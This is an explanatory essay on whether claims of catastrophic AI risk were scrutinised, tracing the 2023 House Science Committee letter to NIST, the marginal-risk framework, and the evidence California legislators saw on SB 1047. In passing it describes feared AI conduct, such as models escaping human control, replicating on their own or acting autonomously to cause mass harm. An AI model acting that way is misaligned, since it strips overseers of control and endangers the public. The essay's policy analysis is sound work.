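# The charge that claims of catastrophic AI risk get too little scrutiny

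## The charge and how to test it

Since 2023, legislators in the United States and elsewhere have considered laws to prevent catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence. Catastrophic risk in this debate means the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, including human extinction. Most proposals apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Supporters worry that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or could escape human control. The best-known proposal is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

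The evidence behind these laws is of very different kinds. Prominent researchers have signed statements, and AI companies have reported worrying findings about their own products. Experimenters have compared how volunteers do on a task with and without an AI model, or have tested the models directly. Many people in the field have also given personal estimates of the chance of extinction. Critics reply that this evidence is thin, that it has shaped legislation anyway, and that nobody would accept such thin evidence as proof that AI is safe or useful.

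### Three claims

That charge contains three claims, and each needs a different kind of proof. The first is that the evidence for catastrophic risk is weak, and a critic has to read the studies to show this. The second is that the evidence influenced legislators anyway, and showing this requires finding out what legislators read, heard and said. The third is that such evidence would never be accepted in support of AI's benefits or safety, and testing this requires looking at an actual claim of benefit or safety and how it was received.

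Any of the three can be true without the others. Weak evidence may not have influenced anyone. A legislator can vote for an AI safety bill because constituents like it, or because it protects whistleblowers, without ever opening a paper on biological weapons. Legislators can also act on a well-supported claim without having checked the evidence, which would justify a complaint about how they decided but not about the evidence itself.

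Risk claims could be held to a lower standard than benefit claims even where the evidence of risk is decent. One controlled trial with a few dozen volunteers is respectable evidence, yet no drug regulator would license a medicine on it. The evidence of risk could also be weak without any double standard, if legislators accept loose claims about innovation as readily as loose claims about pandemics. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examined open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It judged the research on most of the risks insufficient and also called the size of the economic benefits "largely undocumented".

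The claim about weak evidence has a weak form, that the evidence offered so far is poor, and a strong form, that the risk is not real. People arguing about AI legislation often mistakenly move from the weak form to the strong one.

Whether missing evidence counts against a risk depends on how hard anyone has looked. Suppose a model really does make biological attacks easier, and nobody has run an experiment that could detect it. The published record then looks just as empty as it would if the model made no difference. In the language of probability, the ratio

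P(no evidence | the risk is real) / P(no evidence | the risk is not real)

is close to 1, and an observation with a ratio of 1 should leave a person's belief where it was. The ratio drops once somebody runs a study that would probably have found the effect and does not find it. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a negative result multiplies the odds of the effect by 0.20/0.95, or roughly a fifth. So a critic who wants the strong form needs good negative studies. Pointing at bad positive ones is not enough.

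### The House Science Committee's letter

Six members of Congress made an early version of the charge in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, on 14 December 2023. The six, three Republicans and three Democrats, led the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology and two of its subcommittees. President Biden's executive order on AI that October had given NIST the job of setting up an AI Safety Institute. The institute was going to fund outside research, and the members doubted the quality of that research. According to extracts that the office of Rep. Valerie Foushee published in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), they wrote that findings in the AI safety community were "often self-referential" and had not been revised in response to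 expert criticism, and that the field disagreed about its own scope and definitions.

A grant plan prompted the letter. Brendan Bordelon (2023) reported the committee's account in Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. On 2 November, three days after Biden signed the order, NIST staff told committee staff that the agency intended to fund two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. The agency did not mention the plan at a public listening session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

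The letter did not identify the two groups. Two unnamed people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, told Bordelon that one of the groups was the RAND Corporation, a think tank with a long history of government work. The committee's spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny it. NIST replied that it was looking at ways to run a competition and had not made a decision. The RAND partnership is therefore a well-reported plan, but these accounts do not show that it went further.

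RAND was a sensitive choice because its senior staff had contributed extensively to the executive order and because it had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy is a funder close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do most good. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023), a grant record, lists $10.5 million of Open Philanthropy money in October 2023 alone, to be spent at the discretion of RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny. Researchers who spoke to Bordelon complained that effective altruists put too much weight on catastrophic risks for which there was little evidence. They also suspected that the movement's ties to AI companies served to hinder competitors or distract regulators from present harms.

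The House members' own complaint was narrower. In a footnote, they cited a recent RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. RAND spokeswoman Erin Dick said in an updated version of the Politico article that the committee had misrepresented the report, and that it had passed the same quality checks as every RAND report, including peer review. Both sides may well have been right, because a think tank can have its own reports peer reviewed without submitting them to a journal editor who can reject them. The kind of review the report received does not settle whether it was correct.

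The six members made only part of the charge. They said plainly that the evidence was weak, but they were describing AI safety research in general, not only research on catastrophe. They came close to alleging a double standard when they asked NIST to hold AI safety researchers to the same rules of scientific quality as everyone else with a federal grant. They did not say that weak evidence had swayed legislators, and their letter counts against that claim, since it shows that senior members of both parties were already wary in 2023.

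The six lawmakers did not make the strong form of the charge either. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* quotes their praise for NIST's work. They also warned that good methods for evaluating AI systems could take years to develop. Ten weeks later three of them, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, asked the House Appropriations Committee for an additional $10 million for the same institute, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024). The request shows that the three wanted better research and were willing to fund it, but it does not prove that they believed in catastrophic risk, because the institute's remit was wider than that.

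Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, went further than the letter's signers had. Its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) cited the letter to support the claim that AI safety methods "lack scientific validity", which is much harsher than "often self-referential". But it applied the same verdict to claims about AI technologies themselves, which include the industry's promises as well as the warnings. Data & Society was answering a request for public comment on how to evaluate AI models, which NIST had issued on 19 December 2023, five days after the letter. WIRED (2023) could not establish whether the letter had prompted the request.

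By the following autumn the argument over RAND had moved from its methods to its motives. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding documents about RAND's part in drafting the executive order. Cruz listed the Open Philanthropy grants and Matheny's seat on the trust that oversees the AI company Anthropic, and made the matter part of a partisan case about government censorship of social media. Funding and friendships are a good reason to check someone's results but no substitute for checking them, and the letter did not examine RAND's biosecurity findings.

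### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues, who were defending open-weight models, pressed the charge in a more useful way. They built their paper around marginal risk, which is the risk a technology adds to what existing tools, such as internet search, already make possible. For biological weapons, this means asking whether an attacker can get the same information elsewhere and whether a lack of information is what stops the attacker.

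Some invented numbers show why both matter. Say that nine in ten would-be attackers can already find the information they need, and that one in a hundred has the skill to do the laboratory work. Then 0.9% of attempts succeed. A model that gave the information to everybody would raise the figure to 1%. A model that left the information alone but lifted practical skill from one in a hundred to five in a hundred would raise it to 4.5%. A demonstration that a chatbot can recite dangerous facts is therefore compatible with almost no added risk, and it says very little about help with the part that is hard. (With a large enough harm, of course, even a tenth of a percentage point may be worth preventing.)

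Kapoor and colleagues leaned towards reassurance on both questions, based on the evidence available in early 2024. They noted that the pathogen information language models could produce was already public. They cited two new studies, one from RAND itself, which found that language models did not significantly increase access to the relevant information compared with the internet alone. They also suggested that information might not be the main barrier. RAND's result counts against the suspicion that its donors were paying for alarm.

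Their full procedure has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the attacker, describes the risk that exists without open-weight models, describes the defences that exist without them, presents evidence of added risk, estimates how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The team applied this procedure to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biosecurity, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded only the weak form of the charge, that an incomplete study need not be flawed but does not on its own show that open-weight models have increased the risk to society.

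The procedure sometimes counts against the technology. The team found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but open-weight models made them much easier for non-experts to produce. There were already real victims, and defences looked hard to build. The team rated the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. That low rating was for the models of early 2024 and assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, so it does not automatically apply to later systems.

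How much risk a model appears to add depends heavily on the baseline. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, traces the idea to an earlier policy brief by several of the same researchers, which offered two baselines, closed models or the technologies that existed before. A law about releasing model weights calls for the comparison with closed models, while the natural comparison for a law about frontier models in general is a world without them. Updating the baseline at every release can hide the total increase in risk, since each new model may add little to the one before while ten releases together add a lot.

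The paper has relevant limits, most of which its authors state. They set aside scenarios in which AI takes over, and their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot address dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, so a reader who trusts RAND less because of its donors should also trust this paper somewhat less.

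### Four questions for the evidence

The same four questions can be put to a signed statement, a laboratory trial or a guess at the odds of extinction.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other resources they already have. Measuring it requires a comparison, which in a trial means a control group that does the same task without the AI system. A report that a model gave a good answer to an alarming question includes no such comparison.

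One test of a claim is whether outsiders can check it. The House members had a point when they accused outside groups of a tendency to "hide behind secrecy", but that criticism is harder to apply in biology, where some details are an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do harm if it were published. A researcher can withhold those details and still describe the study's design, give the numbers and let vetted outsiders see the rest. Readers without access to the data can still check the cited sources, as in one audit of the citations on biological risk.

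One test of a study is how close its measurements come to the actual harm. Nobody can run an experiment on actual attacks, so every study uses a substitute, and some substitutes are much closer to an attack than others. A multiple-choice virology test is a long way from one. Supervised laboratory work on a harmless organism is closer, though still some way from making a weapon.

One test is whether a study reached legislators, since a poor study that none of them heard of is a problem for science but not for lawmaking. It is fairly easy to document that legislators heard a claim, but much harder to establish that it persuaded them. In February 2023, Matheny spoke to the House Intelligence Committee about synthetic biology and AI as threats to national security (RAND 2023). In June, he testified before the House Science Committee (Matheny 2023, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*).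 Six months later, that committee's leaders wrote to NIST to complain about the state of the research.

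## What California legislators were told before voting on SB 1047

Before a California legislative committee votes on a bill, its staff write an analysis for the members. In it, they explain the problem, quote supporters and opponents, and often propose amendments. For SB 1047, these analyses are the best record of the evidence legislators were given, although members are not required to read them.

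### The bill and its passage

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. Wiener said the largest models of the time had used about a tenth of that computation, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

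Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, ensure it could be shut down, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". From 2026 they would have needed a yearly audit by an outside firm, and the attorney general could have sued those who broke the rules.

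Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

The March version of the definition included a test of marginal risk, counting only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. Assembly staff worried that this wording might exclude a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot, since its creator could just as easily have used a knife. They replaced the test with a narrower exclusion for publicly accessible information, but admitted that this was imperfect because information found online might have come from another advanced AI model. In the final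 text, the exclusion covered information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

Almost no legislators voted against the bill at first. According to the vote record in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, three Senate committees passed it 9–0, 11–0 and 5–0, and the full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. The Assembly's privacy committee passed it 8–0 in June, followed by its judiciary committee 9–1 and its appropriations committee 11–3. The Assembly approved the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 30–9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

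### The Senate analysis

The fullest review of the evidence is the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a 38-page analysis for the hearing on 2 April. Much of its background concerns AI in general, including NIST's framework for managing AI risks and the Biden administration's proposed AI Bill of Rights. On catastrophic risk, staff relied mainly on public statements.

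Staff began with the Asilomar Principles, 23 guidelines that researchers, economists and philosophers drew up at a conference in California in 2017. About 1,200 experts endorsed them, including Demis Hassabis, the founder of the AI company DeepMind. The Legislature had also endorsed them in a 2018 resolution. Staff added emphasis to the principle that AI's risks are potentially catastrophic or existential, partly reminding legislators of a view the Legislature had already endorsed.

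Staff next cited a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter called on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Staff named three signatories: Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Staff also quoted a long passage in which the signatories asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, and said that nobody should build powerful AI systems without confidence that the risks would be manageable.

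The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, had organised a one-sentence statement later that year that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Staff then turned to a report by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Scharre argued that AI systems would become vastly more powerful and spread quickly, that their abilities were hard to predict, and that governments make policy slowly. He concluded that if governments waited for concrete harm before regulating, they would almost certainly act too late. Unlike the two letters, the report offered an argument whose steps a legislator could examine. But the argument was about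 when to regulate, and it rested on the assumption that the harm would be serious.

Signatures like these are some evidence, because the people who build AI systems know things about them that outsiders do not, and company heads rarely name their own product as a possible cause of human extinction. But the one-sentence statement gives no probability or mechanism. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50%, and a legislator cannot tell from the list of names what each signer believes or why.

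The organisations behind the statements also supported the bill. The Center for AI Safety's political affiliate co-sponsored it. The Future of Life Institute, which also publishes the Asilomar Principles, wrote in support and asked Wiener to make it stricter by dropping the $500 million threshold. The statements all predate the bill, so they weren't written to help pass it, but a legislator who treated each as separate confirmation would have overestimated the number of independent sources.

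The same document includes the critics' charge, made by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which wrote that the bill would force developers "to engage in speculative fiction" about nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". Staff answered that this contradicted "the very clear public proclamations" of industry leaders and academics. They quoted the extinction statement again and added endorsements of the bill from Hinton and Bengio. This reply shows that serious people believed in the threat and that Wiener had not made it up, but showing that those people were right would have required some of the evidence behind their opinion.

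Chamber of Progress gave no evidence either, at least in the passages that staff quoted. But not all opponents called the danger imaginary. The larger opposing coalition, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, complained that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger and that the bill would miss "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models".

The analysis comes closest to experimental evidence in three places. Wiener, explaining the 10^26 threshold, said that safety testing by developers and independent auditors suggested that current models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but did "display warning signs" that much larger ones might. In that explanation he named no test and gave no result. The Center for AI Safety's letter of support quoted METR, a non-profit that had tested early versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, as saying it was "no longer obvious"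 that more capable systems would be unable to replicate on their own or cause catastrophic harm. This is a tester's modest judgement about what it could no longer rule out. Staff also quoted testimony to Congress in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described more than six months of work on testing and improving GPT-4 before its release, including checks by outside experts for information about weapons. The quoted passage describes the procedure but does not give the findings on weapons.

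### The Assembly analysis

By June the bill had reached the Assembly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June, opens with three paragraphs from another open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Current and former employees of leading AI companies had published the letter that month. They listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", and said companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight.

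The signatories mainly asked for openness, so their letter is most relevant to the bill's whistleblower protections. It is harder to use as evidence of catastrophic risk, because outsiders cannot check the employees' warning if companies keep what they know to themselves. Staff nevertheless used the letter's wording to describe the problem, and called the bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" in response to it.

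For the rest of the case, they reprinted several pages of the Senate analysis, including the Asilomar Principles, both earlier letters and the lists of signatories. They said they would not repeat what the Senate committee had already covered. A legislator who read both analyses would therefore have seen mostly the same evidence twice, with one new letter in the second.

The Assembly staff looked for numbers when they examined how the bill would work, but they did not apply similar scrutiny to the warnings of catastrophe. One of their concerns was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for a model until somebody else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation that brought a new model under the bill. Staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across so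 much retraining. Leaked specifications suggested that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. OpenAI's own guidance implied that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, 65 million times fewer, were enough to begin changing a model's behaviour. The source for the leak was a Twitter post, which staff warned "may not be entirely reliable".

However, they were frank about how little anyone knew. They wrote that it was "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. Models at the 10^26 threshold "may end up being completely harmless", they said, while better data and design might one day make a model a tenth of that size dangerous. They therefore proposed that a new state body update the threshold from 2027, in line with the scientific literature and technical standards.

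Another staff amendment fits poorly with that admission. The bill had exempted developers from most of its duties if they certified that a model had no hazardous capabilities. Staff removed this exemption, partly because it asked developers to judge a model before it existed, and partly because the bill assumed that models were "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold". Staff did not defend that assumption, which needed a defence if models of that size might turn out to be harmless. The change was milder in practice than its wording suggests, because developers of harmless models were left mostly with planning, security and a risk assessment.

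The Legislature's formal findings in the final text of the bill are also cautiously worded. One is that AI "has the potential" to bring advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. The next is that, without proper human control, future AI "may also have the potential" to help create weapons of mass destruction. Neither finding cites a source, and the one about benefits is worded slightly more confidently. This is slight evidence against the claim of a double standard, because at least in this bill, legislators took both the benefits and the dangers of AI on trust.

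### No uplift figure and no odds of extinction

Neither analysis cites an uplift study or gives a probability of extinction, so the two documents in which committee staff set out the case for the bill don't support the critics' complaint that such figures moved legislators. Members could have seen a figure in another analysis, since FastDemocracy lists a dozen from before the final vote, including several for the appropriations committees and the floor. California Insider's *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats Up AI Debate* includes a short extract from the Assembly Judiciary Committee's July analysis, which refers in general terms to "unprecedented opportunities and significant challenges".

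Staff also left out evidence that would have helped the other side: the two negative studies on biological weapons that Kapoor and colleagues had cited. Legislators deciding on a bill about such weapons had good reason to want to know about the studies, which would have shown that researchers could measure the danger and that the first measurements were reassuring. The results would not have refuted Wiener, who had already said that current models lacked hazardous capabilities.

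A critic can still make the serious complaint from this record that the committees' staff accepted the word of eminent people without asking what measurements lay behind it. This differs from the usual complaint, because nobody misled these committees with a shaky statistic. A year later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of a successor bill, still described SB 1047 as a response to harms that "many experts have warned of".

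### Demonstrations, hearings and lobbying

Legislators also heard about the risk in ways that were less well documented. On 14 August 2024, the day before the Assembly Appropriations Committee voted, Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, spoke at a press conference after a demonstration for California lawmakers of AI's potential dangers. Courthouse News' *California AI regulation bill heads to must-pass hearing* reported Esvelt's view that current models still made errors that would send an attacker down the wrong path. He said the risk was small, "but small does not mean zero", and that models might become good enough in two to five years. So at least one numerical forecast was circulating around the Capitol, though it came from a single expert.

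At the same event, Wiener asked why opponents would fight a bill about something they considered science fiction, and answered that they knew the threat was real. That does not follow, because a company can object to audits and lawsuits whether or not it believes in the danger they are meant to prevent. Ari Kagan, an adviser to one of the bill's sponsors, made a better argument. He said uncertainty was itself a reason for the bill, because the bill would make developers test for the dangerous capability.

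Committee hearings left little time for such questions. At the June hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), the chair allowed each side two witnesses with two minutes each, or eight minutes of main testimony per bill. The judiciary committee had much the same rule, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), and the California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2024) for that day lists SB 1047 among 20 bills. When Wiener began presenting the bill to the Senate's Governmental Organization Committee in April, only its chair and vice-chair seem to have been there. "It is good to hang out with the two of you," he told them, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). That committee passed the bill 11–0. Members also had roughly 50 other AI proposals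 to consider that session, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

Legislators also had reasons to vote for the bill that did not depend on any estimate of catastrophic risk. It protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, which even Chamber of Progress praised. California's largest service-workers' union supported it. Senator Scott Wiener could say that it affected only a handful of very rich companies, and Senate staff noted that leading developers had already promised the White House similar safety testing. After one of the floor votes, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety's political affiliate said in a press release from Wiener's office that the vast majority of Californians were in favour.

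The record doesn't explain the votes against the bill either. Nine organisations had registered outright opposition by the April hearing and 19 by the June one, and the number of senators voting no rose from one in May to nine in August. Lobbying, the amendments or a closer look at the evidence may have caused that rise. By August members of Congress were also commenting on the bill. Zoe Lofgren, who had signed the letter to NIST the previous December, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the bill had moved faster than expected (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

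## The dispute over evidence between SB 1047's critics and supporters

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made the charge more clearly than any other legislator during the fight over SB 1047. In a letter dated 7 August 2024, she told Wiener that little science supported the bill. Wiener answered on 11 August that the dangers were well documented. Both letters have footnotes, so readers can check the sources.

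### Lofgren's letter and its footnote

In the letter, which House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons. She thought the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored existing harms such as misinformation, discrimination and fake sexual images. She also argued that the science of testing was too immature to be a basis for legal duties. Developers could not yet use any standardised test to determine with confidence that a model could cause a critical harm, but their liability under the bill would depend on guidance about such tests. She concluded that much of the bill lacked "a sound evidentiary basis" and asked the Legislature to put it aside for further study.

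Lofgren's point about testing weakens her point about evidence. She could fairly say that the bill asked developers to run tests they did not yet know how to run well. But she could not also treat the lack of test results as reassuring, since by her own account nobody had a reliable way to get them.

Lofgren cited one source for her sentence about mass casualties, the paper on open-weight models by Kapoor and colleagues, who had found the research "insufficient to effectively characterize" the marginal risk of those models. Read strictly, her sentence matches that finding, since insufficient research and little evidence are much the same thing. But she then immediately contrasted "hypothetical" risks with "demonstrable" ones, and a legislator could easily have concluded that researchers had looked at the danger and found it small, which Kapoor and colleagues had not found for biological weapons.

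The paper is also a poor match for SB 1047 in scope. It deals only with open-weight models, whereas the bill covered the largest models, whether open or closed, and it leaves out AI takeover, so it cannot support any claim about existential risk.

Lofgren did not mention better evidence that was available in the same paper. A footnote cites the two negative studies on biological weapons, one of them by RAND. Both dealt with the kind of weapon the bill named, and their results supported her position.

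She also asked for less evidence of the harms she wanted legislators to tackle. She wrote that there was "ample evidence" of misinformation and discrimination by AI, but gave no source. Kapoor and colleagues had also assessed a study of AI disinformation and found that it offered no more evidence of marginal risk than the biosecurity study did. Their paper does support her on fake sexual images, where they judged the added risk considerable.

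Lofgren had a stronger source on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, took public comments and concluded in July 2024 that the government should not restrict such models for the time being. It recommended active monitoring in case risks appeared, which left open the possibility of restrictions later.

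### The other critics

Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, wrote to Governor Newsom on 15 August asking him to veto SB 1047. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they described methods for understanding AI safety risks as "still in their infancy" and the bill as "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks".

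Four days later Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another of the eight, wrote to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the California Assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They welcomed the latest amendments but still saw a "lack of evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law at this time". This letter has more footnotes. One cites testimony by the linguist Emily Bender, which they said had "directly contradicted" many of the bill's assumptions. Another cites a statistical paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which they said had debunked an earlier report of "emergent capabilities" and "sparks of artificial general intelligence". The paper argues that apparently sudden leaps in ability can result from how researchers score their tests. If ability grows smoothly, dangerous abilities should be easier to predict, but that is no reason to think they will not appear. The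 paper also has no bearing on whether a model can help with a weapon.

Even someone who takes the threat from AI entirely seriously could accept the critics' best argument against SB 1047. They wrote that to stop people from making biological or chemical weapons with AI, the country should use federal rules to control the physical tools that the work requires. They added that a California law would not stop someone in another state from releasing a modified model that Californians could then download.

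Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". In a written statement to the US Senate, he had also complained that the media amplified sensational claims about hypothetical harms and paid little attention to balanced ones.

"Hypothetical" can mean that a harm has not happened yet, or that nobody has good reason to expect it. SB 1047 was aimed at models that did not exist, so every harm it addressed was hypothetical in the first sense, just as next year's flood is hypothetical to an engineer designing a dam. Critics who used the word usually also wanted readers to accept that there was no good reason to expect these harms, which requires a separate argument.

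Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, argued in *SB 1047 is Amended* that public policy "should react to known facts" and not to anyone's guesses, including his own, about a technology with a radically uncertain future. He conceded that if the dangerous models supporters imagined did exist, something like the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to deal with them. His disagreement with supporters was therefore mostly about when to regulate. One drawback of waiting for known facts, which he did not dwell on in that passage, is that people may first learn about a weapon of mass destruction when someone uses it.

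Some critics offered opinions much like supporters' expert statements. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, called the risk of rogue AI "significantly overstated" and said people were mistaking the ability to sound intelligent for real intelligence. This claim about what models can do needs testing as much as the opposite claim does.

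Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, barely discussed the evidence of danger in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024), published in Fortune on 6 August. She predicted that the bill would punish developers who could not foresee every use of their models, "shackle" open-source development and "cripple" academic research. She stated these effects as certainties and cited no study, figure or earlier law to support them. Yoshua Bengio replied in Fortune on 15 August with *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), and began by praising her research.

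Li's article was influential. Lovely notes in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that the eight House members cited it prominently, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, in her statement against the bill. He also points out that neither Fortune nor the politicians mentioned Li's AI startup, whose backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's loudest opponents. Li's stake does not make her predictions wrong, just as RAND's donors did not make its research wrong. But her article offered no evidence, so readers had only her standing to go on and should have known about the company.

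### Wiener's five sources

Wiener began his reply of 11 August, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), by saying that the bill was about new pathogens and about cyberattacks that could shut down the electricity grid or the banks, not "Terminator" scenarios, whatever the merits of that debate. He wrote that these risks were "well-documented and acknowledged by the developers of our most advanced frontier models", and cited five sources in support, mainly about biological weapons.

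Wiener cited a remark by Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, from a New York Times column by Nicholas Kristof. Rice said that technology companies should not decide the fate of national security without constraint. She was talking about who should control AI, so her remark isn't evidence of what AI can do.

The most important source was a Bloomberg feature from 2 August. Wiener cited it for the claim that national security experts "have shown" that current models were "rapidly approaching a dangerous level of capability in building biological weapons". The feature's opening, in Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), describes how Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, visited the White House grounds to brief officials on the danger. He carried a box of test tubes holding ingredients that a chatbot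 had helped him identify. *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*, a Bloomberg podcast about the briefing, calls it a "stunt" and dates it to April 2023.

Casagrande knew the subject far better than most people who have written about it, and his briefing alarmed officials. But he showed them a box of ingredients, not a working pathogen, and the demonstration had no control group, so nobody could tell from it how far an expert or a novice would have got with a search engine.

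Wiener also quoted two experts. One, whom he did not name, had tested a model intensively and said that such tools had gone from "absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". The other, Kevin Esvelt, expected that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. The first remark deserves some weight because the expert had used the tools and reported fast improvement, and the bill was about the next generation of models. But without the test results, a legislator could not judge what the tools did well, or how well they did it.

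Two of the five sources came from AI companies. One was the GPT-4 system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with the model in March 2023. The other was written testimony that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave to a Senate subcommittee that July. Wiener used them only to show that both companies had identified help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a potential threat, which they do show. They are also companies' statements about their own products, and they rest largely on work that outsiders could not inspect.

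The last was NIST's July 2024 guidance on generative AI. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, describe it as a companion to a framework "intended for voluntary use". Wiener cited it because it lists these weapons as a concern and advises developers to test for the relevant capabilities. NIST would not have listed the risk without reason, but its advice to test for these capabilities doesn't show that any model has them.

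Wiener's case consisted of a newspaper column, a magazine-style feature, two company documents and voluntary government guidance. None of them was a controlled trial. He called them "substantial evidence of these risks", which is too strong. They are good evidence that well-informed people inside and outside the companies were worried, and Lofgren's word "hypothetical" gave that too little weight. Like Lofgren, Wiener left out the two negative studies, even though the paper in her first footnote would have led his staff to them.

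Wiener's reply was stronger on other points. Lofgren had objected that the bill neglected present harms, and Wiener answered that California legislators usually take up problems one bill at a time. About 30 of that session's AI bills were still pending, and he listed nine on subjects such as deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions. He conceded that NIST had not finished its guidance on dangerous misuse, but it had published a detailed draft in July, and the largest developers had already promised to do similar tests. He argued that waiting for completely clear standards would mean never passing a law.

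Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI and co-sponsored the bill, was less careful than Wiener. Its vice-president for political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, answered the House members in *Setting the Record Straight*. He made the sensible point that society need not wait for perfect information about a risk before reducing it, but he also wrote that AI systems "have already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons". A reader would take that to mean that somebody had got closer to a weapon because of AI, which is more than Wiener had claimed and hard to reconcile with the two negative studies. Gandhi also cited polls, which measured public opinion rather than the risk itself, showing that 77% of likely California voters supported the bill and that 86% of voters nationally believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

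### Opponents' claims about the bill

Opponents who asked for evidence also made claims about what the bill said and how it would affect California. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) checked several of the claims about the bill's contents against its text.

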